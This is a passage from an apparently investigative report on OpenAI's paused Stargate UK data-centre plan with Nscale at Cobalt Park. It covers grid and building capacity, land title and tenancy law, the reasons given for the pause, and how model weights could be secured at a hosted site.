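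The comparison is inexact because Colo-X's 8 MW is power for customers' equipment, while Loughton's 50 MW may include cooling. Baxtel gives DC1 a ratio of total power to computing power of 1.24. Dividing the first phase's power by that ratio gives a computing load of about 14 MW, which DC1 could carry only if its halls ran near the top of Colo-X's range. Stellium says it can cool racks of up to 200 kW, so hosting dense AI hardware is possible, but being able to cool a few such racks doesn't show that the site could power thousands of GPUs.

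Nscale might have built faster with prefabricated data centres. It bought Kontena, which makes them, in 2024, and Computer Weekly reports that they can arrive in months, while a conventional building takes two or three years. Nscale would still have needed land and planning permission, and no evidence of either has emerged at Cobalt Park.

The grid connection is the campus's best asset. At up to 80 MW, it could in principle have supplied all 31,000 GPUs, which would have used about 84% of it. The buildings, with 24 MW together, could have taken only about a third of that load. It is also unclear who has the right to use the connection. Stellium Datacenters describes DC1 as connected directly to the National Grid, while Baxtel lists its utility as Northern Powergrid, the regional network company. A company that leased a shell from the partnerships would not automatically get a share of a connection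 that Stellium or Highbridge controlled.

### Cambois and the £30 billion

The AI Growth Zone has a second, much larger site at Cambois, near Blyth in Northumberland, about nine miles from Cobalt Park. Place North East's *AI growth zone announced for North East* identifies the developer as Renaissance Land, which Blackstone owns, and the operator as QTS, a data centre company. They plan ten buildings at a cost of £10 billion. The article links OpenAI, Nvidia and Nscale only to Cobalt Park.

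The Independent later described Blyth as a Stargate UK site, probably because of the shared growth zone. No lease or customer agreement ties OpenAI to the QTS campus, so construction at Blyth is not evidence of progress on Stargate UK.

The same confusion affects the £30 billion that the government attached to the zone. QTS accounts for £10 billion. The campaign group Spotlight on Corruption used a freedom-of-information request to find out about the rest, and EuropeanPowell (2026), in *Zoned by the Applicants*, gives an account of the answer. The technology department said that the £20 billion was its estimate of the additional investment required to use the site's electricity supply. No company had committed it. Ten large data centres in the region already had planning permission from March 2025, six months before ministers announced the zone. (EuropeanPowell advised on the group's report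 and is a critic of the growth zones, but the description of the £20 billion is the department's own.)

Most of the £20 billion estimate probably relates to power at Cambois, since Cobalt Park could hardly account for most of it. Press reports put Loughton at £2 billion, or £40 million per megawatt for its first 50 MW. At that rate, the 120 MW that Colo-X thinks possible at Cobalt Park would cost £4.8 billion. This is only a rough guide, because costs vary a lot with how many chips a price includes.

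The North East Combined Authority was still using the £30 billion figure in May, the month after OpenAI's pause. Its draft *North East AI Growth Zone Prospectus* (2026) first says the zone might unlock "up to £30 billion" of investment, of which £10 billion is committed. Near the end, it says private partners "are planning to invest £30 billion" over the next decade. It describes Cobalt's data centres as already operational, with plans for major expansion, and doesn't mention Nscale or OpenAI. That description is accurate for DC1 but not for DC2 or DC3.

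### Loughton as a test of Nscale's claims

Loughton was not part of Stargate UK, and Nscale again treated the two projects as separate in a funding announcement preserved in Blackridge Research's *Nscale Raises $1.1 Billion in Largest Series B Funding Round*. Loughton is still useful for judging Nscale's statements about property, because Nscale said it had bought the land there, a claim anyone could check. In March 2026 the Guardian found that Nscale was not the registered owner.

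This does not prove that Nscale's statement was false. A buyer of registered land in England becomes the legal owner only on registration, and the seller's name stays on the title until then, even if the buyer has paid in full. Nscale might have been waiting for registration, or have bought through another company. It might also have signed a contract without completing the purchase, or held only an option, in which case "bought" would have been an exaggeration. The register looks the same in most of these cases, though a notice on the title could indicate a contract or an option.

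There is no known later registration in Nscale's name. *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre* (Ingham, 2026) reports that Nscale said it remained committed to Loughton after Microsoft left the project in October 2026. That commitment doesn't show whether Nscale owns the site.

Clear title would not have been enough to get Loughton running either, because the site faced a grid delay. *Nvidia-backed Neocloud Nscale faces years of delay because UK's 'largest AI supercomputer'* (Cawley, 2026) reported the delay before Microsoft left. Cobalt Park seems to have the opposite problem, with a large grid connection in place but too little finished space to use it.

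Nscale's planned stock market listing may provide better evidence of who owns the land. Nscale (2026) announced on 18 September that it had filed a Form S-1, which American regulators require before a company sells shares to the public. The form has to describe the company's material properties, and investors can sue over serious misstatements in it, so its description of Loughton, and of any interest at Cobalt Park, should carry more weight than Nscale's press releases.

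## Whether OpenAI became a tenant

There is no evidence that OpenAI became a tenant at Cobalt Park, and there is fairly good evidence that it never took any of the GPUs. It paused the project on 9 April 2026, just after the quarter in which it might have started using the first 8,000. Even if it had gone ahead, it would most likely have bought computing power without gaining any rights over the building.

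### What makes a customer a tenant

The leading English case on tenancy is *Street v Mountford*, which the House of Lords decided in 1985. Roger Street, a solicitor, had let two rooms in Bournemouth to Wendy Mountford for £37 a week. The agreement was labelled a licence, and she had signed a statement that it didn't give her a tenancy protected by the Rent Acts. The Lords held that she was a tenant despite the label and the statement, because she had exclusive possession of the rooms for a term and paid rent.

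Lord Templeman, who gave the main judgment, contrasted a tenant with a lodger. A lodger may have a room to himself, but the landlord provides services that require staff to enter whenever they need to. An occupier can still be a tenant if the landlord keeps only a right to enter for inspections and repairs.

Many data centre customers are more like lodgers than tenants. If Nscale had run the servers, as the launch texts suggest, its engineers would have gone in and out of the hall to replace failed parts and maintain the cooling. OpenAI would have been a tenant only if it controlled a defined space and could keep Nscale out of it, apart from agreed visits.

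The space also has to be identifiable. In *Clear Channel v Manchester City Council* (2005), the Court of Appeal decided that an advertising company had no tenancy of the council land where its displays stood, partly because the agreement didn't fix the exact plots. A contract for 8,000 GPUs "across a number of sites" would have the same problem, and more so if Nscale could move the work from one machine to another.

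The difference would matter most if something went wrong with Nscale. A lease is a right in the land, so it can survive a sale of the building, and a business tenant can normally renew it when it ends unless the parties have agreed otherwise. A customer with a services contract has a claim only against Nscale. If Nscale lost its right to occupy the building, the customer might get damages but could not insist on staying.

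Nscale would also have needed a lease or freehold of its own before it could give OpenAI a lease that bound the building's owners. There is no record of Nscale having either at Cobalt Park. OpenAI could have leased directly from the landlord, but none of the launch texts mentions such a plan.

### Where "offtake" fits

OpenAI expressed its interest as a number of GPUs. Companies leasing a data centre hall more often specify megawatts or floor space, so the unit suggests a contract for computing rather than a lease. But OpenAI might have bought the GPUs itself and then needed somewhere to put them.

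| Arrangement | What OpenAI would get | Tenant? | Documents that would show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lease of a building or hall | Exclusive possession of a defined space | Yes | A lease with a plan of the space; a registered title if the term is over seven years |
| Licence to house its own servers | Space, power and cooling, with the operator controlling the hall | Usually not | A hosting agreement, and invoices showing that OpenAI bought the GPUs |
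| Rental of GPUs | Use of machines that another company owns | No | A contract giving the number of GPUs, a start date, a price and a service standard |
| Exploring offtake | Talks about any of these | No | A letter of intent, draft terms or minutes of meetings |

The published record supports only the bottom row of the table. A lease of more than three years must be made by deed, so a long tenancy would have produced a formal document, even if neither company published it.

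Press reports sometimes use the word "lease" for the chips. The business news site Verdict wrote that OpenAI had explored leasing up to 8,000 chips from Nvidia through Nscale. A chip lease lets the customer use the equipment but gives it no property interest in the site where the equipment is kept.

### The missed quarter and the pause

None of the three companies had announced a deployment by the end of the first quarter of 2026. The lack of construction doesn't rule one out, because the first phase might have gone into existing buildings. The unfinished commercial talks that Briefly reported are stronger evidence against a deployment, because a company doesn't normally install thousands of expensive processors for a customer that hasn't agreed a price.

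OpenAI emailed its statement to reporters on Thursday 9 April. In the text Bloomberg quoted, OpenAI said it was still exploring the project and would go ahead once regulation and energy costs made a long-term investment possible. It didn't say what electricity price or change in the law would be enough, and it gave no timeline, as The Next Web (2026) pointed out that day, so nobody could show that the conditions had been met or hold OpenAI to a restart if they were.

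The news site Verdict reported that OpenAI "has not proceeded with the chip leasing arrangement". This is the clearest published statement that OpenAI did not take the GPUs. It did not come from either company, but it is consistent with the rest of the record.

Some coverage made the pause look much bigger than it was. TechRadar's headline, *OpenAI halts £31 billion Stargate UK project over rising energy costs*, used the value of the government's whole package of American investment, none of which was OpenAI's money. The article itself described the £31 billion as wider spending alongside the project.

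OpenAI distinguished the pause from its other work in Britain. It told ITPro that it was hiring, expanding its presence and "delivering on the commitments under our MOU with the Government" (*OpenAI hits the brakes on Stargate UK infrastructure project*). The memorandum has no binding commitments, and the part OpenAI mentioned was about using AI in public services, which doesn't require a data centre in Tyneside.

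### Why OpenAI stopped

OpenAI ranked energy first, alongside regulation. Industrial electricity costs roughly four times as much in Britain as in the United States, Norway, Sweden or Finland, according to The Next Web's July article. By a rough calculation, the first 8,000 GPUs would use about 17 megawatts at the rate planned for Loughton, or about 152,000 megawatt-hours in a year of continuous running. Every extra £100 per megawatt-hour would add about £15 million a year.

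Building 17 megawatts at Loughton's reported cost would take about £700 million, or £140 million a year if the equipment lasted five years. So each extra £100 would add around 11% to the yearly cost of the buildings and hardware. That is enough to push a company comparing sites towards another country, but probably not enough to stop a project it badly wanted. British electricity was also expensive in September 2025, when OpenAI announced the plan.

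Nscale's other projects give mixed evidence on energy. It put €695 million into supplying 66,000 GPUs to a Microsoft campus at Sines in Portugal, more than twice the 31,000 planned for Stargate UK. The Next Web attributes this to better energy prices and easier planning in Portugal. But Nscale also has a British project with BT and Nvidia, which The Next Web reported in July was proceeding. It would use up to 14 megawatts at three existing BT sites. That is about a fifth of the power that all 31,000 Stargate UK GPUs would have needed, but about four-fifths of what the first 8,000 would have used. Nscale and its partners evidently thought a project close to the size of that first stage could work at British energy prices.

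According to Computer Weekly, "regulation" in OpenAI's statement mostly meant copyright. The government had first planned to exempt AI training from copyright, but after a backlash from musicians and other artists, it adopted a holding position in late March that didn't open copyrighted works to AI developers. The pause came about two weeks later, which is consistent with Computer Weekly's account.

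The connection to Stargate UK is weaker, because the project was planned to run finished models, and a rule about training in Britain would not directly affect a model that OpenAI had trained in America. Whether importing such a model could itself infringe copyright is a separate question of English law. A company might still avoid a country whose copyright policy it dislikes, or hope that pausing an investment would make ministers more flexible.

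Two opposition members of the House of Lords gave Computer Weekly different views of OpenAI's complaint about regulation. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, called regulation "laughable" as a reason, because the rest of Europe has similar rules and copyright disputes. He thought energy costs, wider economic risks and overstretched investment plans were more plausible. Chris Holmes, a Conservative, took the complaint more seriously. He said the government had left everyone "in limbo" by avoiding a decision on copyright, and he wanted a general AI bill. Holmes was arguing for legislation he already supported, and his remarks don't reveal what OpenAI's managers were thinking.

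Bill McCluggage, a deputy chief information officer for the government until 2012, accepted that energy and copyright were real concerns but doubted that they fully explained the pause. He pointed to OpenAI's expected stock market listing, the rising cost of infrastructure, fragile chip supplies and doubts about how soon AI would bring a return. He also suggested that OpenAI might be pressing the government for clearer support. Bloomberg similarly reported that the pause came as OpenAI "reins in ambitious spending plans" ahead of the listing.

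The best support for this view comes from outside Britain. A month before the pause, OpenAI and Oracle dropped plans to expand their flagship data centre at Abilene in Texas. Talks had dragged on over financing and OpenAI's changing needs, according to Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* (2026). In Norway, OpenAI never concluded its deal for capacity with Nscale, and Microsoft took the space. OpenAI did not go ahead in either place, though neither has British electricity prices or copyright policy, which suggests that these were not the main obstacles in Britain.

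These reasons are compatible. OpenAI may have decided to spend less overall, then cut in Britain partly because energy was expensive and copyright rules were uncertain. A company reducing its spending will usually cut where costs are highest and the rules least certain. This is an inference, since OpenAI has not publicly given its listing as a reason.

The sites also may not have been ready. Computer Weekly found no planning applications for new capacity at Cobalt Park, and the existing data centre was not then equipped to run 8,000 GPUs. One of the Guardian's unnamed sources said the project never had a chance of being built. But OpenAI's hesitation could have caused the lack of preparation as easily as resulted from it, because Nscale had little reason to pay for fitting out a hall before its only announced customer for the project had signed.

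### The Guardian's findings of July 2026

The Guardian reported on 3 July 2026 that OpenAI had apparently not visited a key site before the launch, citing official records and unnamed people familiar with the preparations. The records showed no meetings between OpenAI or Nscale and the North Tyneside authorities, and Nvidia's one meeting with the regional authority came five months after the launch. The unnamed sources said the government had hurried the deal.

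Nscale replied that its chief commercial officer had been to North Tyneside. This is compatible with the records, because Nscale did not mention a meeting with the council, and the executive could have toured the business park with the landlord without one. The reply makes it harder to claim that nobody from the project ever looked at the area, but it concerns Nscale and does not affect the point about OpenAI.

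Freedom-of-information law gives access to recorded information that public bodies hold. It doesn't cover a private landlord's files, and Cobalt Park is private property. OpenAI, or a property consultant acting for it, could have visited the buildings without telling the council. The requests would also miss unrecorded conversations. A council can refuse a request if finding the material would take more than 18 hours, although it normally has to say so. A reply that it holds nothing could also be wrong if its search was incomplete.

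A local council's records would not include meetings with ministers in London. If the government arranged the deal centrally, as the sources said, the technology department or Downing Street would hold most of the paperwork. The missing local records therefore support the claim that the project had little local preparation, but they can't establish who started it or how quickly.

The records prove very little about whether OpenAI became a tenant. A company can lease an existing data centre without speaking to the council, which would become involved if the work needed planning permission. Expanding to 31,000 GPUs would probably have needed permission, so the absence of meetings is stronger evidence about the larger phase than about the first.

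The report that OpenAI never visited is more useful, if it is right. A company about to sign a long lease would almost certainly inspect the building first, while a customer renting thousands of GPUs might leave that to the operator, at least at first. So OpenAI's apparent absence fits a services contract better than a lease. It also suggests that the talks had not got far, because OpenAI's security staff would presumably want to see a building before the company put its most valuable model there.

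The sources' account of a hurried deal is plausible, since the companies and the government published their announcements on the evening the visit began. But the sources are unnamed, and some may have wanted to protect themselves after the pause. Emails between the department and the companies from August and September 2025 would be better evidence.

### Microsoft's departure from Loughton

Microsoft had gone much further with Nscale than OpenAI had. It had agreed to take the capacity at Loughton, where Nscale expected the chips in the first quarter of 2027. A July report in Slashdot's *Planned UK Data Center Delayed Until 2030s Over Power Grid Delays* (2026) describes Microsoft as "signed up as its anchor tenant". By then, the site's trouble getting electricity was already public.

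On 29 September, Euronews' *UK's biggest AI supercomputer may have to wait until 2030s* (2026) reported that the supercomputer might be delayed until the 2030s. Within three weeks, news came out that Microsoft had pulled out. Microsoft's contract may have allowed it to leave if the power did not arrive by a certain date, or the two companies may have agreed to end the contract. It is not clear whether Microsoft paid anything.

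Loughton is a reason for caution about any customer that a developer announces. Microsoft was large and creditworthy and had a firm agreement, but it still did not end up using the site. OpenAI had no known agreement. If it had signed one at Cobalt Park, that would have been good evidence of a deal but weaker evidence that the GPUs would ever run there.

Microsoft withdrew from the Loughton site but remained an Nscale customer. *Nscale loses $1.02bn in six months* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Nscale, in its September listing documents, disclosed contracts worth up to $88.4 billion with Microsoft and the AI company Anthropic together. Anthropic's share is up to $44.6 billion, which leaves as much as $43.8 billion for Microsoft. Those figures date from before the withdrawal, but Loughton was only one of several projects, and Microsoft also had agreements with Nscale in Texas, Norway and Portugal.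 A customer that buys computing power can often move its order to another building, whereas a tenant would first have to deal with its lease.

### The position in December 2026

As of early December 2026, nobody is known to have announced a restart of Stargate UK, a signed contract for it or a GPU running under its name. In July, The Next Web was still quoting OpenAI's statement from April. The project is best described as paused, since that is OpenAI's own word, though it has now been paused for longer than it was active.

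The newest documents come from Nscale's attempt to list its shares in New York. Rijo dates Nscale's first confidential draft to 17 February 2026, when Stargate UK was still officially going ahead, and its public filing to 18 September. Wheatley thought Microsoft's withdrawal could put the listing at risk, but Nscale was still pursuing it on 12 November, when it filed an amended prospectus.

In September, Nscale counted $103.4 billion of active and contracted commitments from customers. Subtracting the maximum for Microsoft and Anthropic leaves about $15 billion for everyone else. An OpenAI contract for 8,000 GPUs could fit into that remainder many times over, so the totals don't rule one out. Nscale might also consider such a deal too small to describe separately. But there is no positive evidence of a contract, and one would be hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that it was only exploring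 the project.

Even if OpenAI had signed a contract with Nscale in 2025, it could easily still be waiting for working machines. By the November filing, Nscale had about $105.8 billion of active and signed contracts, of which only $6.4 billion (about 6%) were active, according to Dina (2026), in *Nscale’s IPO filing shows $5.5bn of debt*.

Nscale is less able to take on a revival of the project now than it was at the launch. Its debt rose from $137.4 million at the end of June to $5.5 billion at the end of September, and it lost $1.69 billion in the first nine months of the year on revenue of $307.5 million. Dina reports that the campus for Anthropic alone needs at least $30 billion more. Anthropic, a direct competitor of OpenAI, is now Nscale's biggest customer. Nscale could still return to Cobalt Park, where a first phase would be small by comparison, but that phase would have to compete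 for money and staff with projects that already have signed customers.

Any change is most likely to appear in later versions of Nscale's prospectus. If OpenAI goes ahead with its own listing, its prospectus should describe its large commitments to buy computing power, which might include a British one. Ministers' written answers in Parliament could also help if the question is precise enough. An MP who asks whether the government still supports Stargate UK would probably get a general reply about investment. It would be more informative to ask whether the department has seen a signed agreement between OpenAI and Nscale, and on what date.

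## What local serving puts on site and who could reach it

If OpenAI had served a closed model from Cobalt Park, the machines there would have held complete copies of its weights, probably a hundred or more. Nscale would most likely have owned and maintained those machines, in which case its engineers could have handled them and changed their firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls the hardware. OpenAI could still have kept the encryption keys.

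### Storing data in Britain is a different service

OpenAI already stores some customers' data in Britain without Stargate UK. OpenAI's *Expanding data residency access to business customers worldwide* lists the United Kingdom among the places where business customers can store content such as conversations and uploaded files, a service called data residency. At first the service did not cover inference, the work of producing an answer, in Britain. VentureBeat's *OpenAI now lets enterprises choose where to host their data* reported that OpenAI offered to keep inference in a chosen region only in the United States. A London bank could therefore store its chat records in Britain while a GPU in another country processed its questions and generated the replies.

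OpenAI's help pages now treat data storage and inference as separate settings. *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT* lists the regions available for storage, which include Britain, and separately lists those for "GPU execution". OpenAI can store data in a country without keeping model weights there, but it needs the weights there to guarantee local GPU execution.

Local serving can be limited, as it was in the United Arab Emirates, where OpenAI also has a Stargate project. The country became one of three regions with inference residency, according to tbreak's *OpenAI UAE inference residency is live*. Customers there could use only GPT-5.2 on local machines, although OpenAI had already released the GPT-5.6 family. Some processing, such as authentication and analytics, could also leave the region. A British ministry that asked only whether a model ran in Britain would not learn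 about limits like these.

### Which model would have run there

Nvidia expected GPT-5 to run on the British machines, but OpenAI named no model at the launch. OpenAI might instead have sent an older model, as in the Emirates, or a smaller one that cost less to run.

It could also have used an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download. Nscale already offers one, Kimi K2.5, according to a list of posts on its website. The operator's access to the weights would then hardly matter, but its access to users' questions would matter just as much.

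OpenAI's intended customers, including banks and national security bodies, would probably have wanted a better model than one they could download themselves. But OpenAI left itself room to refuse. In an undated statement, *OpenAI for Countries: Our Approach to Security*, it wrote that some advanced models might carry risks "incompatible with certain deployment environments" and that it would assess the risk of each new model before deploying it. So even with a signed contract for 8,000 GPUs, OpenAI might not have deployed its best model on Tyneside. The rest of this section assumes a closed model, because nobody needs to steal weights that are free to download.

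### How the weights would reach the GPUs

An encrypted copy of a model is useless without the key, so where the files are stored matters less than where a usable copy exists. The table traces the weights from OpenAI to the site and through to deletion, assuming OpenAI controls the keys.

| Step | What happens | Usable copy on site? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Move | OpenAI encrypts and signs the weights, then sends them over a network or on encrypted drives | No |
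| 2. Store | Drives at the site hold the encrypted files | No, as long as the key is elsewhere |
| 3. Release the key | OpenAI's key system checks the destination and sends the key | Not yet, but the site now has everything it needs to make one |
| 4. Load | The servers decrypt the weights and spread them across the memory of several GPUs | Yes |
| 5. Answer requests | The GPUs use the weights to produce replies, and only the replies leave | Yes, for as long as the model runs |
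| 6. Update | A new version goes through steps 1 to 4 while the old one may still be running | Yes, possibly of both versions |
| 7. Delete | The servers clear their memory, OpenAI destroys the keys, and staff wipe or destroy the drives | No, if no key or unencrypted copy remains |

Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes such a design, in which the encrypted model stays "inert" until it reaches a destination that has passed a check. The signature in the first step lets the site confirm that nobody altered the files on the way.

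OpenAI would have the most control before it released the key, when it could refuse to do so. Afterwards, withdrawing the key would stop servers from loading the model again, but it would not remove copies already in memory. To remove those, OpenAI would have to shut the servers down or get Nscale to do it.

The fourth step also depends on where the decryption happens. If a server decrypts the weights in its main memory before passing them to the GPUs, there is briefly a second usable copy. In an ordinary hosted service, the company that supplies the machines "can read anything in host memory", as Cohere's *Security Model* puts it. (Cohere is a Canadian AI developer. Its warning applies to servers without confidential computing, hardware protection for data in use.)

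In some ways, weights are more exposed during serving than during training. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting weights in GPU memory, points out that developers serve models from rented GPUs and shared data centres in many places. Weights also stay the same across millions of requests during serving, whereas they keep changing during training. A copy at Cobalt Park might have stayed in memory for weeks or months, through many staff shifts and repairs.

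### How many copies 8,000 GPUs could hold

A hypothetical model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take up about one terabyte (TB). These figures do not describe any OpenAI model. The weights would fit on a portable drive but not on one GPU, so each running copy must be split across several.

The realistic group sizes are eight GPUs and 72. A case study by vCluster, which supplies software to Nscale, describes a demonstration in which ten Nscale servers held 80 GPUs, or eight each. Nvidia also sells rack-sized systems with 72 GPUs, and SiliconANGLE reports that Nscale will use these for Microsoft in America.

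- **Eight GPUs per copy:** each GPU holds about 125 gigabytes of the model. The first phase of 8,000 GPUs could hold 1,000 copies, and the full 31,000 could hold 3,875.
- **72 GPUs per copy:** each GPU holds about 14 gigabytes. The first phase could hold 111 copies, and the full plan 430.

The actual number of copies would be lower, because some GPUs would be spares or doing other work. Storing each parameter in two bytes would double the size of each copy but not change the number of copies, if each copy still fitted in its group of GPUs.

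All of these copies would be identical, so the theft of one would be as bad as the theft of a thousand. More copies would mainly mean more machines to protect and more repairs to supervise. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, warns that a thief can still steal a model from a less secure copy even if the rest of the system is well protected.

Copies of the model weights in GPU memory are unavoidable, but the site needs very few on its drives. One encrypted master copy and a spare could supply every server in the building. OpenAI should be able to list every stored copy, and a long or uncertain list would be a bad sign.

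### Four ways to host the servers

OpenAI's control over the machines would have depended on which of four common arrangements it chose.

With a **leased shell**, OpenAI would rent an empty building such as DC2 or DC3, fit it out and run its own servers there. Stellium Datacenters offers powered shells, which would come with an electricity supply but no computing equipment.

With **colocation**, OpenAI would put its own servers in a working data hall that another company runs. The host provides space, power and cooling. Stellium also offers cross connects, the cables that link customers to networks, and "remote hands", meaning its staff can do physical work on a customer's machines.

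**Dedicated servers.** Nscale would own and maintain the GPUs but reserve them for OpenAI, which would install its own software.

In a **managed cloud**, Nscale would run the model as well as the machines. Nscale's *Shared Responsibility Model* for AI services gives the company control of the base model weights, the software that serves them, the GPUs, the network and the building. Customers control what they send to the model and who can use their accounts. Nscale divides control differently for customers who rent only computing power.

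The next table shows who would normally control what. It is partly inference, because the companies have published no contract. "Host" means the company that runs the hall, which could be Stellium or Nscale.

| | Leased shell | Colocation | Dedicated servers | Managed cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | OpenAI; the site owner keeps agreed rights of entry | The host; OpenAI may lock its own cage | Nscale, and also the host if Nscale rents the hall | Nscale, and also the host if Nscale rents the hall |
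| Power | The site owner up to the building, OpenAI inside it | The host | Nscale or its host | Nscale or its host |
| Hardware | OpenAI | OpenAI | Nscale | Nscale |
| GPU firmware | Nvidia writes it, OpenAI installs it | Nvidia writes it, OpenAI installs it | Nvidia writes it, Nscale installs it | Nvidia writes it, Nscale installs it |
| Network | OpenAI | OpenAI in its own racks, the host beyond them | Nscale; OpenAI can set rules on its own servers | Nscale |
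| Administration | OpenAI | OpenAI | Nscale for the machines, OpenAI for the software on them | Nscale |
| Keys to the weights | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI, if it insists on this | Probably Nscale |

In most of the rows, control shifts to Nscale in the move from colocation to dedicated servers, because Nscale takes over the hardware, firmware installation and part of the administration. The security of OpenAI's weights would therefore have depended more on whether it bought or rented the GPUs than on whether it had a lease.

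Even if OpenAI had used dedicated servers, Nscale would have had a lot of control over the systems beneath OpenAI's software. Nscale's *Bare-metal performance without the complexity* (2026) describes a shared system that manages all the physical machines and the network between them. Each customer gets its own servers, with no virtual machine (a software imitation of a computer) between the customer's program and the chips. This reduces the risk from other customers, but Nscale would still have run the shared system. Nscale's *The lifecycle of a node* (2025) says the company also configures the servers' firmware and their management controllers, which are small separate computers through which an operator can control a server remotely.

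The network equipment maker Cisco (2026) describes much the same division for companies that rent out GPUs. The provider looks after the building, power, cooling, GPU hardware and underlying network. The customer secures everything it runs on that infrastructure, which is more work than with an ordinary cloud service.

People other than the engineers in the hall could also reach the servers. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists support staff and those with privileged access to the host machines, storage, network and data centre as people who should be unable to see weights or keys. Some of them could work in another country. If Nscale had rented space at Cobalt Park, a second company would have controlled the outer doors. That would be normal for Nscale, whose announcement about a $1.4 billion loan describes its services as running in both "Nscale-owned and colocated data centers".

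OpenAI relies on other companies' buildings, and says on its security page that its products run on "trusted cloud providers". Stargate UK was unusual because the host would have been such a new company.

### Which form "offtake" fits best

"Offtake" best fits dedicated servers, since Nscale was to deploy the GPUs that OpenAI might take. *The GPU fleet that fixes itself* (Ahner, 2026) describes a similar arrangement as Nscale's usual model, in which Nscale designs the data centres, owns the hardware and runs the software that manages it. A managed cloud is less likely, because OpenAI has its own serving software and would have little reason to hand its weights to Nscale to run.

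This is still an inference, because Nscale might have been only the host if OpenAI had bought the GPUs instead of renting them. Nscale's other products don't settle the question. On its website, Nscale offers managed cloud services, dedicated GPUs and data centres, and its entry in the Intellectual Property Office's *Trade Mark Journal No.2026/009* (2026) also covers colocation and the rental of data centre facilities. But a trade mark entry only shows what a company might want to sell under its name, so it can't establish what Nscale agreed to sell to OpenAI.

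The companies could also have mixed the forms, with OpenAI renting Nscale's servers but demanding a separate locked hall, its own guards and sole control of the keys. A large customer with valuable weights would have good reason to ask for all three.

### Security levels since 2024

RAND's 2024 report is the usual starting point for judging whether such an arrangement is secure enough. RAND interviewed about 30 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry, then defined five security levels by the attackers that a system at each level could probably stop.

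| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of measures for a site that holds weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls and an access log |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted attempts | Guarded data centres, logged visitors, keys in a management system, monitoring of all copies |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | A few central stores of weights, approval by more than one person, searches for unauthorised devices |
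| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Output limits built into hardware, no personal devices near the machines, confidential computing |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network (except those in production use), supervised access for everyone |

Stargate UK would have needed at least SL3. RAND leaves insiders out of SL2, although it calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. Nscale's engineers would have been insiders even though OpenAI didn't employ them, since their jobs would have given them physical access to the machines. The plan to serve national security customers is an argument for SL4, because foreign intelligence agencies would obviously be interested in such a site.

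RAND treats "on-premises deployment", where a separate organisation runs the model independently, as a distinct environment. Dedicated servers at Cobalt Park would have fallen between that and OpenAI's ordinary online service, because OpenAI would have run the model itself, but on machines that another company could open and repair.

The experts agreed much less about the higher levels than the lower ones. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Some also wanted to cut the number of people with authorised access to the weights to the low tens, which others considered unnecessary or impractical. A data centre with round-the-clock shifts could easily employ more people than that, so Cobalt Park could have met the stricter limit only if maintenance staff could work without being able to reach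 the weights.

OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024), published in the same month as RAND's report, proposed six measures. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for "advanced AI"*, OpenAI wanted weights to stay encrypted until they were on the GPU, and only authorised GPUs to be able to decrypt them. It also wanted customers' systems to be safe from flaws in the provider's. These were proposals for the industry to develop, made 16 months before the Stargate UK launch, and they don't show what OpenAI had in place.

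In its statement on security for its country projects, OpenAI promises that no person or organisation will get access to its models "without our direct approval". OpenAI could still approve an Nscale administrator under this promise, and the promise doesn't establish that an unapproved one would be technically unable to get in. In *Security on the path to AGI*, OpenAI says it works closely with partners on physical safeguards where it is expanding its infrastructure, but this is too general to show what Nscale would have had to do.

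The newest detailed guidance is much stricter. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published a first draft of requirements for RAND's highest security level, which they hope AI companies can reach by 2028 or 2029. The draft would keep weights in "weight enclaves", isolated groups of machines that run only approved and signed code. Each enclave must be inside a single building, so a Stargate UK spread over several sites would have needed a separate enclave at each one. Any transfer too big for an enclave's outgoing data limit must travel on encrypted physical media.

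That standard would not have suited Stargate UK as OpenAI described it. The draft covers a company's internal use of its models and forbids any connection to outside networks. Banks and hospitals would have needed to send in questions from elsewhere. RAND said in 2024 that more research was needed before a model that serves the public could meet SL5. A closed system for one national security customer, with its users inside the secured network, might come closer to fitting the standard.

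The buildings would have been a problem too. Thiergart and colleagues call for shielded rooms and double-door entrances that let in one person at a time, and they warn that companies can't add such features at short notice. DC1 is a telecoms hub where many networks meet, so engineers from other companies presumably come and go. One of the empty shells would probably have been easier to secure, though slower to bring into use.

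The draft's acknowledgements include the heads of information security at OpenAI and at Fluidstack, another company that rents out GPUs. This doesn't mean that either company endorses the draft, but OpenAI is almost certainly aware of these standards.

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends RAND's advice beyond weights to the techniques and design knowledge that make models better, which a person can sometimes pass on in a short conversation. The software OpenAI would have installed at Cobalt Park to run its models efficiently might have contained some of this knowledge, and encrypting the weights would not have protected it.

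### Five safeguards, and how to tell when one is missing

An outsider would learn most about a hosted site from five of the dozens of measures in the standards. Several of these five also appear in OpenAI's *Supplier Security Measures* (2025), its standard terms for suppliers. Nscale would presumably have had to accept those terms or stricter ones.

#### Separate control of the keys

The company that maintains the machines should not also control the keys that decrypt the weights. OpenAI would keep the keys in a system outside the site and release them only to servers that had passed its checks. OpenAI's supplier terms require encrypted storage and a dedicated key-management system, but they let the supplier run that system. This may be adequate for ordinary business data, but for weights it would give Nscale both the encrypted files and the keys to decrypt them.

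One warning sign would be a key system in an account that Nscale administers. Another would be a server that can reload the model after a repair without a new check by OpenAI.

#### Two-person access

Two-person rules prevent anyone from entering a sensitive area or making a critical change alone. RAND includes multi-person approval in SL3, and Thiergart and colleagues require two people for unescorted access to the most sensitive areas. In 2024, Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* reported that OpenAI used multi-party approval for access to weights on its own research systems.

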